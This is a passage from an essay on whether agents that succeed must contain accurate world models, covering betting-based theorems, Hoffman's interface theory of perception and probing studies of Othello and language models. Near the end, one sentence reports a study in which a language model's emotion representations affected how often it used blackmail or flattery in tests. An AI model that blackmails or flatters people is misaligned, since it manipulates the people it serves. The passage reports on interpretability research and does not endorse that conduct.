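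With 10 attempts, "more than $k$" is a much better bet than "at most $k$" if $k$ is 0, and is impossible if $k$ is 10. A robot that bets well will switch to "at most $k$" somewhere in between. If the true chance of success is 0.5, "at most 4" has a 38% chance of being right and "at most 5" has a 62% chance, so the robot should switch at 5. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.45. More attempts give a finer estimate.

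A robot that relied on the false figure of 0.3 would switch at 3, because it would calculate that "at most 3" comes true 65% of the time. The actual rate is 17.2%, and "more than 3" comes true the other 82.8% of the time. The robot's failure rate on this goal is therefore 1 − 0.172/0.828, or about 0.79. The false figure was harmless in the robot's original task, but it does a lot of harm when the robot has to place bets like these.

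### How much accuracy the theorem demands

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at a depth of 2. This is useless, since a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The limit falls to 0.11 at a depth of 51 and to 0.03 at a depth of 501. The depths are large because each attempt in the betting scheme uses two sub-goals, so ten attempts need a depth of 21.

In principle, even a poor agent needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it can do that for goals with 5,001 sub-goals, the limit on the error is again about 0.03. Such agents may be hard to find, though. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose actions based only on their current state and goal. They proved that unless such an agent is optimal,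 it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some long enough goal.

The theorem constrains a model less when an event is rare. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling down the stairs whenever it crosses a landing. At a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.02, twice the probability of a fall. The limit is this loose because the robot is more likely than not to have no falls in any run of up to 68 crossings, so under the betting scheme, a robot that treats falling as impossible will place the same bets as one that uses the true figure.

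Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents, or agents whose goals have limited depth, may never learn some improbable transitions. This fits the constructivist view, because the agent can still reach its goals without knowing them. But the agent's success is a poor guide to which gaps in its knowledge a designer should accept, because the failure rate doesn't measure how serious each failure is. A robot that rarely falls has a low failure rate, even if a single fall could destroy it.

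They also proved that agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action need no transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. If all the actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is equally good, whatever the probabilities are. So even a perfect policy for immediate goals puts no limit on the error. The robot's bets are more informative because they compare the chance of one event with a number of repetitions.

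The proof doesn't require an agent to succeed at every possible goal. Determining one transition probability takes about as many either-or goals as there are attempts. But these goals are unusual, and few people would build a robot whose goal was for its battery to survive at most three searches in ten. Researchers have used simulations of evolution to study the separate question of whether an animal's several goals would push its perceptions towards the truth.

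### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. Their agents first explored by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and then planned with what they had learned. A simplified version of the betting scheme tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For each amount of exploration, the researchers averaged the errors over ten agents:

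| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at at least one goal. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average, so the theorem's worst-case condition seems stricter than it needs to be.

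The table also shows that asking longer questions made little difference when an agent had explored for only 500 steps. Most of the error was presumably the agent's own, so further questioning could not remove it. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on its own model, their method will return that model, whether or not it is true. The method recovers the environment's real probabilities only to the extent that the agent succeeds there.

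The experiment showed that a model inside an agent can be read from outside. It couldn't show whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one, because these agents planned with explicit models.

Lu and colleagues studied agents that are competent in only some places. They required success only at goals that isolate one transition, rather than at all goals, and proved that the agent must be accurate about the transitions it handles well. They also proved that, for goals at which the agent does badly, someone could construct a false model under which the same behaviour would look successful. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent at those goals would then form wrong beliefs about the environment.

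They tried this in a maze with 625 positions, using agents that had learned from a limited amount of random wandering. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agents consistently found near-optimal routes, but when they put a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed it, the agents behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An agent can therefore succeed reliably with a model that is accurate in some places and badly wrong in others, as long as its goals require only the accurate parts.

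### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. The theorem still holds when random choices are allowed, but the limits on the error are looser. The failure rate also has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin before every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

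Cifuentes also found much simpler goals. In the original scheme, the either-or goal for ten attempts has to list all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. His goals have only two alternatives, such as the battery surviving three searches in a row or running flat in five in a row. If the agent prefers the first, then $P^3$ is probably at least as large as $(1-P)^5$, and enough comparisons of this kind give a precise estimate of $P$.

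The other assumption was that the agent can always see which state it is in. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually return to the relevant state without noticing and try again there, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent needs to know the transition probability only for its first decision, and it may reach its goal without knowing it.

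This version of the theorem establishes only that if an agent succeeded at these goals, its policy would contain the probability. It explains little about how the agent could learn that probability. An agent that can't tell states apart can't count how often one follows another, so it would need another source of information, such as feedback from someone who could see the states.

### Coping with a changed environment

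In all these results, the agent's goals change while its environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier asked what an agent must learn in order to do well when the environment changes.

Suppose you are deciding whether to take a tent to a picnic, and your only evidence is a barometer. Storms occur on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and on 10% of the others, so when it reads low, the chance of a storm is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. You would make the same predictions whether you thought that storms cause low readings or that low readings cause storms.

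Now someone jams the needle at "low", and you know it. If storms cause the readings, the chance of a storm returns to 30%, but if the readings caused the storms, it would still be 79%. Someone who takes the tent only when a storm is more likely than not would leave it at home in the first case and take it in the second. To choose well both before and after the change, you need to get the direction of causation right.

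Richens and Everitt extended this to networks with any finite number of variables. They considered changes that fix or alter a variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. For almost every decision problem of the kind they studied, the best policies across all these changes determine how the variables that influence the agent's success affect one another, and with what probabilities. If the policies fall slightly short of the best, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and some weak causal links may be missing. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies that fall only slightly short of the best.

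The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, one variable might change how widely another varies without changing its average. If only the average matters to the agent, you can't infer the connection from its choices. A larger restriction is that the result applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers the picnic, because taking a tent doesn't change the weather, but not the can-collecting robot, because searching drains its battery.

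Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A complete table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal in a fixed environment. But if a state includes both a storm and a barometer reading, the table usually doesn't show which causes the other. A constructivist could reply that people learn about causes by intervening and seeing what happens, which is still experience. But she would have to accept that when the environment changes, only one of two theories that fit all her past experience would remain viable.

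### From success to a match

These theorems bring viability and correspondence much closer together. Failure rates and regret measure how well an agent reaches its goals, which is what constructivists care about. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent learned or about its internal workings, and they derive a match between its policy and the environment from its success. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain rules acts as if guided by probabilities, but those probabilities could be wildly wrong. The newer result ties them to the actual environment because it requires the agent to succeed.

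It is less clear whether an agent has a world model just because someone can work one out from its policy. A robot could in theory contain an enormous table with the right first action for every goal. You could calculate the battery's chance of surviving from the table, but nothing in the robot would ever do so. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows". So their theorem doesn't establish that the agent has knowledge in the factive sense, even when everything its policy implies is true.

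According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical machine could store a table with an answer to each. A real agent that succeeded at all the goals would have to calculate its answers from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a plausible inference about how such an agent would work, but it isn't part of the proof.

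The constructivist's best objection, which also applies to the lift, is that all of these proofs start from a list of states or variables that the designers chose and used to phrase the goals. So the agent's model matches the world only as its designers divided it up, and nobody has shown that the world itself is divided that way.

Realists can again answer that the designers chose the word "low" but not how often a low battery survives a search. The designers also can't divide the charge levels however they like, because the theorem requires transition probabilities that stay the same whatever the agent did beforehand. The version of "high" that covered both three and four quarters of a charge would fail this test.

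Several divisions may meet this requirement. A list of a building's four floors and a list of its forty rooms could both have stable probabilities, and one agent might succeed with the first and another with the second. Realists should therefore stop claiming that success forces an agent to find the one correct division. They can still say that both agents are right, since an accurate list of floors doesn't contradict an accurate list of rooms. That is enough for most realists who think a model matches the world by sharing its structure.

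Von Glasersfeld would have added that nobody could confirm the match, because nobody has access to the true probabilities. Lu and colleagues' test partly supports him, since it requires the true probability of a transition, or a reliable estimate of it, to determine whether the agent's version passes. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues lets an observer infer a match from the agent's success alone, without comparing its model with anything. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if an observer sees an agent win at least half of its bets on every either-or goal, its failure rate can't be above 0.5. At a depth of 1,001, that limits the error to about 0.03, whatever the true probability is.

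But she has to be able to recognise a low battery, and if she can do that, she could just as well count how often it survives. Both methods rely on her experience of the states, so the conclusion of the comparison argument doesn't change. She has good evidence of a match, as long as her way of telling the states apart is sound.

Outside a laboratory, there may be no observer who can see the states, and an agent can judge its success only by what it observes. Cifuentes notes that the theorem fails if the goals concern observations instead of states. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could work out those probabilities from the policy. This is much closer to von Glasersfeld's description of a knower who organises experience without access to anything beyond it.

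Most environments are more informative. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one leads to a kitchen and the other to a storeroom. A robot that has to see a fridge within ten steps should go forward in the first corridor and turn back in the second. To do this reliably, it has to keep track of which corridor it is in. A hidden difference that affects later observations can therefore matter to goals about observations, and a robot with many such goals will have reason to represent it.

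Some hidden differences never affect any observation, like the difference between the two sets of gears in the closed watch. No goal about observations could force an agent to be right about these differences, so constructivists are correct here that success doesn't require truth. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities such an agent's policy would reveal.

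## Whether selection favours useful perception over true perception

The theorems about agents with many goals start from a list of states that somebody has drawn up. Animals have to rely on senses that evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those senses were accurate. Von Glasersfeld concluded that we cannot infer from adaptation whether knowledge matches reality. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, of the University of California, Irvine, goes further and argues that natural selection favours perceptions that don't match reality.

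### Perception as a desktop

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets you open or delete a file, although nothing inside the computer is blue or rectangular. On their view, physical objects, and even space and time, belong to an interface that evolved in our species to guide action. Hoffman and Prakash (2014) argue in *Objects of consciousness* that when you see a lion, something in the objective world makes you see it, but that thing "almost surely doesn't resemble a lion".

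Most realists about world models can accept that the file isn't blue, because they only require a representation to match the structure of what it represents. A working desktop matches the file system in this way, as the robot's simplified map matches the office. Each icon stands for one file, and when you drag an icon to the bin, the file goes too. Hoffman's group denies that perception needs even a structural match. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues write in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that the space of perceptual representations may have no isomorphic or homomorphic relation to the world. The desktop can't settle the matter, because engineers designed it to match the file system, and the group's main argument is a theorem.

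### The theorem

Prakash and colleagues compare two animals that have to choose between foods they know only through sensory signals. Each state of the world $w$ has a payoff $f(w)$, measured in evolutionary fitness. The animals have the same senses, and both know the payoffs, how common each state is and how likely each state is to produce each signal. Both can therefore work out $P(w \mid x)$, the probability of each state given a signal $x$.

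The "Truth" animal finds the most probable state for each signal, looks up the payoff of that state and chooses the signal with the highest one. The "Fitness-only" animal averages over all the states that could have produced the signal,

$$F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x),$$

and chooses the signal with the highest average. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods:

| Food | Share of supply | Payoff | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 |
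|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Signal 1 most probably means fair food and signal 2 most probably means poor food, so the Truth animal chooses signal 1, which is worth 5 on average. But signal 2 means excellent food one time in five, which raises its average value to (0.2 × 20) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.6 × 3) = 6.6, so the Fitness-only animal chooses it. In a large population, the Fitness-only animal's descendants would drive the Truth animals to extinction.

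Part of the theorem is true by definition. The game scores animals by expected payoff, so an animal that maximises expected payoff can't make a worse first choice than one that maximises something else. The rest concerns how often it does strictly better. Over all possible payoff functions and all possible frequencies of the states, Prakash and colleagues put the probability at no less than

$$\frac{|X| - 3}{|X| - 1},$$

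where $|X|$ is the number of different signals. That is one in three for 4 signals and 98% for 101.

### What the winner has to know

The Truth animal is an odd representative of accurate perception. It could work out that signal 2 means excellent food a fifth of the time, but it ignores this because it acts only on the most probable state. Prakash and colleagues chose this rule because the most probable state is the guess most likely to be true, but the rule can discard most of what the animal knows. An animal that kept track of all the probabilities and acted on them would choose signal 2.

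The Fitness-only animal also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose it believed that excellent food made up 1% of the supply instead of a seventh, with the other two foods equally common. It would expect about 3.8 from signal 1 and 3.5 from signal 2, and so make the same choice as the Truth animal. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, examines whether fitness needs truth in Hoffman's models or whether a short cut is enough. In this example a short cut is enough, because selection could build in a preference for signal 2. But an animal with only that preference, like the robot with a stored rule, has no world model, so it can't be an example of a false model that works.

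Hoffman's group doesn't believe that perception estimates states of the objective world. The abstract of the 2021 version of *Fitness Beats Truth* presents the theorem as following from the assumption that it does. Read this way, the theorem is a good argument against the theory that seeing means picking the most probable scene, but a weak one against a realist who thinks that brains keep track of probabilities.

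### When a middling amount is best

Hoffman's group also ran simulations that compared different ways of sorting the world. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. We can give the frog's pools eleven levels of salt and use a list of payoffs from the same paper:

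| Salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the frog can see only two colours. If it sorts pools by amount, levels 1 to 6 look red and the rest look green, so a red pool is worth 11 on average and a green one 9.2. If it sorts them by payoff, levels 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red, so a green pool is worth 17.6 on average and a red one 4. When offered one pool of each colour, a frog that picks the better colour averages 11 if it sorts by amount and 17.6 if it sorts by payoff. Moving the boundary between low and high amounts raises the average for sorting by amount to 12.5 at most. In the simulations by Hoffman's group, strategies that sorted by amount effectively died out.

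Prakash and colleagues expect payoffs like these to be common, since an animal can die from too little water or too much.

The payoff-sorting frog isn't obviously making a mistake, because the pools that look green are good for its eggs. Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, published the objection that the simulations only compare a true representation of payoffs with a true representation of resources. Hoffman replied, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perceptual experiences represent neither payoffs nor objective features truly, and are just good enough to beat the competition. In the simulation, though, green does go with high payoffs, much as the behaviour of Ramsey's chicken goes with poisonous caterpillars. The frog can't perceive the difference between water that is too fresh and water that is too salty.

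### Payoffs that depend on the facts

The same group argues in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020) that payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of amounts. If the eleven levels of salt had different payoffs in random order, the payoffs would have a one in 39,916,800 chance of rising steadily with the salt. But payoffs in nature aren't random. Water slightly saltier than the ideal is usually almost as good, and Berke and colleagues point out that if similar amounts had unrelated payoffs, perceiving the amount would be useless.

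The figure of 98% depends on the same assumption. Prakash and colleagues let payoffs vary arbitrarily from state to state, so the payoff of the most probable state may be far from the average payoff for its signal. If payoffs vary smoothly and each signal narrows the state down to a small range, the two will be close and the animals will usually make the same choice. Sorting by payoff can still beat accurate perception when payoffs are smooth, as it does in the frog example.

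Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, offers counterexamples in which an animal has to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful. For example, red berries might be edible in summer and poisonous in autumn, while blue ones are the reverse. If the two colours are equally common in both seasons, an animal learns nothing about the payoff from the colour or the season alone. It has to register both, and both are facts about the world. Something in the animal has to represent the colour and the season even if, as a defender of Hoffman could say, the animal need only experience the verdict "edible". Whether the animal has an accurate model depends on what it represents, not on what it experiences.

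### An animal with more than one need

Berke and colleagues' frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Suppose a meal is worth 10 in the freshest pool and one less at each level, down to 0 in the saltiest. For the frog that sorts pools by their payoff for eggs, meals in red and green pools are both worth 5 on average, so colour doesn't help it find food. The frog that sorts by amount chooses red and gets 7.5 on average. If both needs arise equally often, the first frog still does better overall, with a total of 22.6 against 18.5 for one choice for eggs and one for food. If meals are worth three times as much, the second frog does better, with 33.5 against 32.6.

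Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because at any moment both animals face the same ones. That holds for an animal that recalculates its averages from the probabilities of the states, but not for a frog whose colours evolved to fit one set of payoffs. Changing needs create another problem, because an animal that perceives only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to look for salt or for fresh water.

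Berke and colleagues used simulated evolution to test the effect of having many needs. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents, each with a random pattern that determined which of eleven amounts of a resource it saw as red and which as green. In each of 100 rounds, an agent knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour was worth more on average and chose a resource of that colour. It could choose the other colour when the payoff function changed, but its pattern stayed fixed. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour in the pattern had a 0.1% chance of mutating. The simulations ran for 1,500 generations.

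A pattern counted as veridical if a single boundary separated the colours, so that they preserved the order of the amounts. Only about 1% of the possible patterns are veridical. The researchers excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall with the amount, because these favour veridical patterns automatically. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions:

| Payoff functions | Simulations where a veridical pattern was the most common |
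|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The functions were random, so many were alike. In further simulations with only two functions, veridical patterns won every time when the functions overlapped by about 10% and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half.

These results depend on perception staying the same when goals change. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, it could have a separate interface for each need. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. But they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception, and that Hoffman's theory may suit a dung beetle, which might have only one goal for its ball of dung.

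The agents' perception is also "veridical" only in a very coarse sense, since they only learn to tell low from high. Hoffman could add that the programmers built in the order that the agents preserved.

Changes in the environment may have a similar effect to changes in goals. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues added environmental changes to Hoffman's model and found that an organism with at least partly accurate vision did better.

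### Keeping the distinctions that matter

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), proved a general result about animals with one fixed way of perceiving and many tasks. If $f$ is the payoff function for a task, the importance of telling two states apart is the average squared difference between their payoffs over all the tasks:

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big].$$

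For the frog, salt levels 3 and 9 both have a payoff of 10 for eggs, but for larvae their payoffs are 8 and 2. If the two needs are equally common, $\sigma^2$ is (0 + 36)/2 = 18, so a frog that can't tell these levels apart loses some payoff. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, merging two states loses none.

Dalla Riva proves that the best way of perceiving keeps every distinction the tasks require, provided the animal has enough different percepts. He calls this ecological veridicality. Adding kinds of task can increase the number of necessary distinctions but never reduce it, and "fitness beats truth" is the special case of a single task. An animal with too few percepts has to give up some distinctions, and which ones it should give up depends on how often the tasks arise and how much they matter.

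As with the robot's map, the frog's needs determine which differences are worth perceiving, but the differences exist regardless of those needs. Dalla Riva's measure may exaggerate how many distinctions an animal needs to perceive, because it scores perception by how accurately the animal can estimate payoffs. An animal that only has to pick the better of two pools can often do so with poor estimates.

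*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through every case in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the task is to report the first digit. An agent that sees only the first digit has one bit of information and is always right. An agent that recognises 01 and 11 but can't tell 00 from 10 has 1.5 bits on average, yet is right only 75% of the time.

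So less information can be better if it is the right information. But Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues made 135 comparisons in which one agent kept all of another's distinctions and added more. The agent with more distinctions could do better in 90 of them and equally well in the other 45, because it could always ignore the extra distinctions. In this model, accuracy can be a disadvantage only if it uses up resources or takes the place of something more useful.

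### Using evolution to argue against perception

Hoffman's argument relies on organisms, genes and resources, which by his own theory are parts of an interface. Bagwell objected in 2023 that this makes the argument self-defeating. In *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, Hoffman and his co-authors reply that scientific theories have a limited scope.

One can legitimately start from a theory to show that it undermines itself. If standard evolutionary biology implied that organisms were illusions, realist biologists would have a problem, whatever Hoffman believed. But such an argument shows only that one of its assumptions is wrong. A realist would sooner give up the assumption that every payoff function is equally likely than the belief that organisms exist.

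Hoffman could instead rely on the abstract mathematics of selection, which applies to anything that varies and reproduces and can be stated without reference to genes. But this mathematics applies to human vision only if human vision really is a product of selection, which is a claim about the world. Von Glasersfeld could avoid this difficulty by offering his theory as merely useful. Hoffman can't easily do the same, because he draws a conclusion about what the objective world is not like.

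### Beliefs that help because they are false

The robot's false battery figure neither helped nor harmed it in its original task. *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), by the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, asks whether evolution has given people false beliefs that are useful in themselves. They exclude false beliefs that are useful only by luck, by-products of a system that is useful for other reasons, and cautious policies that don't require a false belief. For example, if a snakebite is a thousand times worse than a needless jump, a hiker should jump away from a curved stick whenever the chance that it is a snake is above one in a thousand, even if she doesn't believe it is one.

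McKay and Dennett conclude that positive illusions, such as an unrealistically good opinion of oneself, are the only adaptive misbeliefs among the candidates they considered. Wilson and Lynn (2010) instead think that adaptive misbeliefs are common but that the evidence for positive illusions is weak.

A helpful falsehood differs from a resource-saving approximation in that correcting it would leave its owner worse off even if the correction required no extra resources. The frog with two colours has only an approximation, because it would lose nothing by seeing eleven under that condition. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) analyses this kind of inaccuracy with a model in which an organism's fitness depends on both its errors and the resources it uses to process information. As processing becomes more efficient, the best-adapted organisms in the model make finer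 distinctions.

A contributor to Leiter Reports recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The error helps if the animal always flees when a predator looks 20 feet away and would otherwise flee too late, because it then compensates for a bad rule. An animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would be equally safe. If the error affected all distances, the animal would also think its burrow was closer than it was.

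False beliefs can also help when other agents respond to them. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both wrongly believe that cheating a cooperator yields only 2, and each expects the other to cooperate, they will cooperate and get 3 each. If both learn the truth, they may end up with 1 each. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents whose mistaken view of the payoffs sustained cooperation in this way. But an agent who suddenly saw the real payoffs could gain in the short term by exploiting her neighbours, so the delusion benefits the group while depriving the individual of that gain. Players who knew the payoffs but disliked cheating would do just as well as the deluded ones.

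All of this is consistent with the result that extra distinctions never hurt, because that result assumes that an agent responds to them in the best way and that nobody else reacts.

### When a loss function does the selecting

Dalla Riva's proof about the best way of perceiving doesn't depend on reproduction, and he intends it to cover systems trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. A loss function, which measures those errors, replaces the payoff function, and an internal representation that the network uses for several tasks replaces perception. The best shared representation would distinguish inputs that the tasks treat differently, if it had room for them. A network trained for one task could merge all inputs that require the same output, as the frog merges water that is too fresh with water that is too salty.

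His proofs that a population will reach the best representation, or the best one its mutations allow, are about natural selection and don't establish that gradient descent will find it. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues likewise caution that applying their results to learned systems would require accounting for the training procedure and the limits of whatever decision rule uses the representation. The proofs also don't show whether a network will discard distinctions it doesn't need, since there may be no penalty for keeping them.

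## What trained neural networks turn out to contain

Since the proofs don't settle what gradient descent will produce, researchers have trained networks and examined their internal activity. In most of these experiments, they train a network only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a board game or a turn in a taxi ride, and never show it the board or the streets. If its internal activity still comes to match the board or the streets, then training for successful prediction was enough to produce the match.

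### A network that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, you need to know each disc's current colour, which a list of past moves doesn't give directly.

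Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

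They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when they applied it to an untrained network, which is still much better than always answering "empty", which is wrong about half the time. An untrained network's activity still depends on the moves it receives, so a probe can extract some information about the board from it.

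### Why a probe needs an intervention

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. You can estimate how worn a car's tyres are from its odometer, but turning the odometer back won't restore the tread. Researchers therefore edit the activity that a probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match the edit.

Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe indicated a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have led to the altered board, so it could not have appeared in training, but the edit still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

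This is also a good answer to Newman's objection that structure is too easy to find, because editing an arbitrary pattern wouldn't produce the legal moves for a different position.

The first study needed fairly complicated probes because linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. They were about 75% accurate at telling black, white and empty squares apart, but 99.6% accurate when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. Adding a fixed pattern of activity was then enough to flip a disc, with only 0.10 errors on average.

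The network's categories suit its task and also match the board. A constructivist can point out that the network had organised the board around its task, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so the two descriptions have the same structure.

The network's internal board explains only part of its play. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Late in the game most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network used both methods. *Revisiting the Othello World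 Model Hypothesis* (2025) retests the idea on seven families of models, including the language models LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models 39,585 place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places the probes hadn't seen, probes of the largest model scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

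Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that such a score could be misleading. If a model encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies from its training examples, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. They tested this by training probes without any places from one country and then having them predict the locations of places in that country. The error more than doubled, though it stayed well below that of random guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place.

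In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz ran a more demanding comparison by replacing the language model with static word embeddings, lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near which others. Probes that predicted coordinates from these embeddings scored about 0.5 to 0.6, although no network had processed the names. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to the names of American universities. Embeddings for particular Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name, scored 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same places.

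Much of the language model's remaining advantage came from putting places in the right country, which alone is enough for a score of 0.96. Its typical error was still much smaller, about 760 kilometres compared with 2,450 for the Wikipedia embeddings. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training, none of the representations gave useful coordinates for places there.

This weakens the evidence for a detailed map more than the evidence for a match with real geography. People write about neighbouring places in similar terms because those places share languages, institutions and weather. Word associations therefore reflect some of the world's geography, and a system can acquire a rough match from them without working out where anything is. Even a perfect list of coordinates wouldn't be a world model unless the system used it to predict something. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged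 this limitation by calling such representations ingredients of a world model.

There is some evidence that models use the information they represent. Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron in Llama-2 at different activation levels while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book appeared, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study of a newer and more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues identified the emotion a story character was feeling from the model's internal activity. They also found that these emotion representations affected the model's behaviour, including how often it used blackmail or flattery in tests. Static embeddings could identify many of the same emotions in a similar set of stories, but they don't produce behaviour, so this comparison can't explain away the effects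 of changing a model's representations.

### Whether different networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one learned from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea behind it, that images and text are both projections of the same underlying reality, and good models of either should approach that reality's statistical structure.

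To test this, researchers can give photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model. They pick one photograph, such as a beach scene, and find the others that the image network represents most similarly. They then check whether the captions of those photographs are also the ones that the language model represents most similarly to the beach scene's caption. The test requires no probe or list of correct answers because it compares the networks only with each other.

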